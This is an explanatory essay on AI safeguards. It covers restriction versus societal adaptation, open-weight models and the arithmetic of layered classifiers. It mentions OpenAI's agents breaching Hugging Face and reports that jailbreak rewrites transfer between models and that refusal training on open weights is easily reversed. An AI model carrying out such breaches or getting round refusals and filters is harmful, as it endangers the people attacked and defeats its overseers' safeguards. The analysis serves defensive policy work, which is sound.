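Some critics conclude that society should rely less on restricting AI and more on coping with it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions gain a few months at most and depend on a single point of control, so one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat them. They compare AI with the early internet, where worms spread across networks and caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by paying people to report vulnerabilities, testing software automatically and delivering fixes faster, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. For years, anyone has been able to download free tools that find software flaws far faster than people can, and these tools became mainly defensive.

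They admit that this transition was painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. A few months of delay might have been valuable then. They are also arguing mainly against government control over which models companies may release, which is far more intrusive than a company filtering its own product. Their argument is therefore a stronger case against depending on filters than against having them.

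Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They say that limiting who gets a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They therefore want to supplement the existing limits with measures that reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread.

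People also disagree about whether open-weight models help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The safety researcher Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

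### The case for several layers

Most developers combine safety training, classifiers and account monitoring, which can be strong together even if each is mediocre. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three.

Layered filters work less well when their mistakes overlap. If half of the attacks that beat one layer also beat the next, 2.5% get through, 25 times as many as if the layers failed independently. This is a realistic concern when the layers are similar language models, since about half of the rewrites developed against one leading model in EvoHarmBench also got past another. Classifiers that use different signals, such as wording, the model's internal computations and account behaviour, should share fewer mistakes. False positives can also add up across layers. Three filters that each wrongly block 0.5% of requests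 could together block up to 1.5%, unless the early filters send suspicious requests to the next one instead of blocking them, as in Anthropic's two-stage design.

Critics of layered defence disagree about what is wrong with it. The Forum AI author accepts the layers but thinks companies spend too much on classifiers and too little on training the model to use good judgment. On this view, an output filter that has to stop many answers is a sign that the training has failed. Forum AI mostly works on evaluating and improving models' answers, so its author has an interest in that conclusion.

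Iyer doubts that training is so reliable, because research suggests that a model trained not to use an ability still has it, and people can undo the training. Williams-King and colleagues consider such training a late addition to a system that nobody designed to be secure. They would prefer systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety, or at least an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm. That would be better than any filter, but they acknowledge that the guarantee would have to cover human intentions, which are difficult to formalise. No developer sells a general-purpose chatbot with such a guarantee, so for now the choice is between imperfect layers of protection.

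The layers also differ in whether they still work when somebody moves to an open-weight model. The company's classifiers and account closures apply only to its own service, and AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse the training that teaches a model to refuse. Measures outside the model are unaffected. A company that sells synthetic DNA, for example, can screen its orders and refuse a dangerous sequence, whether the customer got it from a filtered chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook.
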